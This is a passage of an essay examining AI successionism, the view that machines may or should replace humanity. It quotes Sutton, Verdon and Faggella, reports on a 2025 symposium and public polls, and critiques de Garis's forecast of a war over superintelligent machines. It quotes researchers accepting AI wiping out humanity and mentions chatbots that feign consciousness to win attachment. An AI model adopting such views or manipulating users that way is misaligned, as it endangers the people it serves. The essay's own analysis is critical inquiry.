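Richard Sutton has gone further in public than most senior AI researchers. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. David A. Price, writing a *Wall Street Journal* essay about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics", asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. According to the extracts on Slashdot, Sutton answered that nothing about human DNA is sacred. If we really were holding the universe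 back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

Sutton's approval was conditional, and he didn't claim that the condition holds. His answer is still hard to reconcile with what he told Patel in the same year, that change should be voluntary, because people wouldn't agree to be exterminated. He also warned Patel against the idea that being here first entitles humans to always have things their way. But our claim not to be killed doesn't depend on having arrived first, since a newborn baby has it too.

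Guillaume Verdon is harder to classify. In July 2022 he published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* with a co-author who writes as bayeslord. In it he calls himself and "parts of e/acc" post-humanists, which implies that other parts aren't. He compares loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He wants intelligence to leave biological bodies, which doesn't require anyone to die but gives no reason to object if they do. He also tells readers not to worry about successors with no inner life, because he thinks conscious minds will outcompete them. He gives no evidence for this, and competition could just as well favour a machine that feels nothing and needs fewer resources.

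Dan Faggella hedges much less in saying that machines should succeed humanity. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore quotes him telling Price that the home of all moral value until the end of the universe won't be opposable thumbs. In a post reproduced in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. But he approves only of a worthy successor, so he could consistently oppose most of the machines that anyone is likely to build.

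Others who get the label have said only that machines will win. Kulveit quotes "The future of AI is already written", in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil claim that our only real choice is whether to hasten the automation revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate all work. Someone could accept their forecast and still want humans to own the machines and live well on what the machines produce. Barnett thinks human extinction would be very bad.

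### A symposium and its guest list

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers. The audience applauded loudly when Faggella said that people could either tie their moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes" or ask the cosmic questions.

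Afterwards a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where their views varied. Some were transhumanists who wanted to keep some version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and he said not everyone would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said, "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it." He didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

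Samuel writes that this is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. Faggella seemed less sure of its popularity. He told Brad Carson, a former congressman and one of the speakers, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson.

Her reporting is good evidence that some people at leading laboratories are successionists. It doesn't show how many there are or what they get to decide. If 2% of a company's 5,000 employees held the view, that would be 100 people, enough for a good-sized symposium. People also go to such events out of curiosity or, like Carson, to disagree.

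Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price something similar. He has often heard AI researchers say over dinner that a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. He thinks few people believe this, but that those who do hold "stations of great influence". Lanier is a well-known critic of Silicon Valley, though, and people say things over dinner that they would never act on at work.

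Larry Page would be the strongest example, since he and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Google's parent company, but we know his views only through other people. Sutton has great prestige, but Landymore points out that he doesn't make the decisions at any big technology firm.

Samuel also lists investors and executives who have cheered e/acc on. Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints" in a manifesto, Garry Tan of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator invested in Verdon's company, and Sam Altman told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". These are signs of enthusiasm for speed, which is commercially attractive. Andreessen also wrote in his manifesto that people "will always be the masters of technology", which is the opposite of succession. Altman's company has since come out against surrendering human control.

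There is little sign that successionists direct any leading laboratory. The view could still do damage on a smaller scale if a company relies on a few people to test its models for dangerous behaviour and one of them thinks human extinction would be fine. We would learn far more about how common the view is from an anonymous survey of laboratory staff than from a guest list.

### The critics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think the influence is much deeper. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that a bundle of related ideologies, which they call TESCREAL, drives the race to build human-level AI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that AI will soon transform everything), Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the online movement that formed around Yudkowsky. Effective altruists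 try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they have, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They would prefer engineers to build testable systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose, which would suit most Terrans.

The reply in *Asterisk* objects that the acronym lumps together people who disagree with one another. This objection is clearly right about succession. Torres counts e/acc as a variant of the same bundle, yet Verdon wants to speed up AI development and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut it down. Descent from eugenics also doesn't make a view false. But the comparison with eugenics has some force against Faggella, who has written of a successor "above man as man is above rodents". If intelligence can place a machine that far above us, it could also place some people above others, and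 anyone who uses such a scale should explain why it doesn't apply among humans.

Fortune (2025) reported Yoshua Bengio as saying that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". He was talking about AI risk in general, and I doubt his argument would persuade a committed successionist, who thinks extinction might be acceptable if the successors were better than us. Better estimates of the risk can't settle this disagreement, because it is about the value of what we would lose.

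Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism would spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. It is sad for them that progress may make their own skills obsolete, and nobody wants to be on the losing side of history. A belief that relieves all this discomfort at once has an advantage over other beliefs. Successionism lets builders see themselves as heroes with history on their side, and expect a good future. Kulveit thinks chatbots may spread it too, because some of their personas get people attached to them by claiming to be conscious.

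De Garis fits this account fairly well, since he became a Cosmist after years of dread about his own work. But he still had nightmares afterward, so Cosmism can't have relieved his dread much.

One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* complains that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. This seems right, since a person who believes that AI may kill everyone can also feel important and heroic. Still, someone could test Kulveit's account. If it is right, successionism should be more common among people who work closer to the most advanced AI. If it turned out to be just as common among philosophers with no stake in the industry, its arguments would probably explain more of its appeal.

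Kulveit answers the arguments briefly in an appendix. He thinks successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be good, then treat it as support for the kind we are likely to get if nobody intervenes. He accepts that a future humanity might choose succession, but wants people to become much wiser first, individually and collectively.

Samuel wants critics to offer a vision of their own, which she calls a new humanism. Pope Leo, in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, urges people to "remain profoundly human". Samuel finds this inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. She wants a humanism that helps us decide which changes to embrace and which to refuse. She starts from the idea that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic viewpoint from which a superior species could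 outrank us. This is a good answer to people who appeal to the universe, but not to Shiller, because things would have value to his digital minds too.

### A show of hands

De Garis ended his talks with a yes-or-no vote. He asked whether his listeners "feel personally that humanity should build artilects", which the question describes as "godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that these "might decide, in a highly advanced form, to wipe out humanity". In the 2008 paper, he reports that the result usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, and he infers that such an even split will make the war more bitter.

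These votes are weak evidence of public opinion. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are unusual, and this audience had just heard a speaker who chose the names of the two sides to favour one of them. The question also doesn't specify how large the risk is, so one listener may have pictured a one-in-a-million chance and another a 50% chance.

Even taken at face value, the votes don't support de Garis's inference about bitterness. He noticed that most of his listeners were "highly ambivalent", as he was. An audience can split evenly when each person leans only slightly one way or the other and nobody would fight about it.

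American adults lean heavily towards the Terrans in representative surveys. In a 2023 survey published by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues in 2025, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. When the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none at all, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a ban and wrote the questions, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Neither question asked about replacing humanity, which would presumably have been even less popular.

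AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but that doesn't make them Cosmists. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher who thinks this and keeps working might be a Cosmist in de Garis's sense, but might instead think that others would do the work anyway, or hope to make it safer, and the survey doesn't show which.

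Differences between countries may matter more for war than divisions within them. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans did. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. (Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population.) Liking AI products is very different from wanting a successor to humanity, but it might make a government slower to forbid building one.

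### What has come true so far

De Garis predicted a public debate, then Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties, then sabotage and assassinations, and finally war. By late 2026 the debate has reached the public, as the ballot measures against data centres show.

The predicted political parties haven't appeared, unless we count the tiny US Transhumanist Party, which Zoltan Istvan founded in 2014 and which many Cyborgs would like. Donors have instead given money to the existing parties. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and others put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. Carson, the dissenter at Faggella's symposium, helped start a rival fund. Both sides assume that companies will keep building AI.

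There has also been violence. Introducing an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, recorded in June 2026, Qureshi mentions a Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. This is close to what de Garis forecast for the heads of "brain builder" companies, but he expected the attackers to be afraid for their species. The people Sun calls AI populists are angry mainly because they think corporate elites are gathering power at everyone else's expense, and she expects the anger to last until people feel they will share in the gains. Governments can respond to that anger by sharing out money and cheap electricity, but they have no similar compromise to offer Terrans, who don't want artilects built at all.

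Scattered violence can go on for decades without turning into a war. Many opponents of abortion believe that it kills millions of innocent people, and since 1977 the National Abortion Federation has recorded 11 murders and 42 bombings aimed at American abortion providers, but no civil war has followed. The dispute over slavery did lead to a civil war, which killed around 700,000 people, but by 1861 the two sides held separate territories and had their own governments and soldiers. Supporters and opponents of superintelligence are not divided by territory in this way and mostly live in the same neighborhoods.

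### The first strike

De Garis argues that the Terrans can't win once artilects exist, so they have to act while the Cosmists are still only human. He expects them to seize a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by the middle of the century, and to kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs in a worldwide purge. They would accept a few million deaths to save billions of people. But he also expects the Cosmists to follow the Terrans' arguments closely and to have an army ready.

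Fear of a rival's future strength has helped start real wars. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that both sides would usually prefer some deal to war, because war destroys things they both want. States sometimes fight anyway because they can't trust each other to keep the deal, especially when one is about to become much stronger. A Cosmist might sincerely promise to protect the Terrans once he had an artilect, but nobody could make him keep his word. Inspections would reduce this problem by letting each side check that the other wasn't about to pull ahead.

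Nearly everyone would rightly call the purge mass murder, even though a crude count of lives can favor it. If killing 5 million people were certain to prevent artilects, and 8 billion people were at risk, the purge would save lives on average whenever the chance of extermination was above one in 1,600.

The count also leaves out the Cosmist army. Suppose the purge led to a war that killed 4 billion people. Even if the war was certain to prevent artilects, it would save lives on average only if the chance of artilects exterminating humanity was otherwise above 50%. If the war had an even chance of preventing them, that chance would have to be above 67%. A Terran who also counts future generations would accept war at a lower chance of extermination. Still, Terrans who believed de Garis's forecast would have a strong reason not to strike first.

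They would also have no world government to seize, and the lack of one would hinder a worldwide purge as much as it would a worldwide ban.

Today's proposals for a first strike target machines. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a dominant AI, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres, and that this threat could deter everyone from trying. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If that data centre belonged to a nuclear power, the strike could start an enormous war that neither side wanted. Such a strike seems more likely to lead to de Garis's war than a purge of engineers does.

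### Would billions die?

De Garis gets his billions of deaths by extending a curve through three past wars. He puts the dead at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If deaths grew by the same percentage every year from 1810 to 1942, and went on growing at that rate until 2090, a major war would then kill this many people:

| Dead in the Napoleonic Wars | If the Second World War killed 50 million | If it killed 100 million |
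|---|---|---|
| 1 million (de Garis's figure) | 4 billion | 17 billion |
| 5 million | 660 million | 2.9 billion |

Five million is closer to the estimates of historians who count civilians, as de Garis does for the later wars. So replacing one doubtful number from two centuries ago changes the forecast by a factor of six. His own higher figures give 17 billion deaths, but the United Nations expects the world to have about 10 billion people.

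He also chose his three wars selectively. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, when the lower version of his curve gives about 4 million. No war since 1945 has killed more than several million people, but the curve reaches 600 million by 2026.

In a 2018 article in *Science Advances*, Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found no reliable trend in their size. The relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before we could rule out luck as the explanation. For any size above about 7,000 battle deaths, roughly 30% of the wars that reach it also reach ten times that size. If this pattern continued far beyond any war yet fought, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths would be about 1,300 years. That implies roughly a 4% chance of one before 2100, though the uncertainty is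 enormous.

A 4% chance of a billion deaths is still worrying, and existing weapons could kill more. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people. De Garis is right that a war this century could kill billions, but his curve is poor evidence for it.

A nuclear war over artilects would probably require one nuclear-armed government to be determined to build them and another to be willing to fight to prevent it. In late 2026 the United States and China are competing to develop AI, and neither wants to forbid it. But American voters are much more wary of superintelligence than their president is. If a later American government banned it while China carried on, the United States would have both the Terrans' reason to strike early and the nuclear weapons to do so.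 The two countries therefore have a good reason to agree on inspections before either passes a ban.
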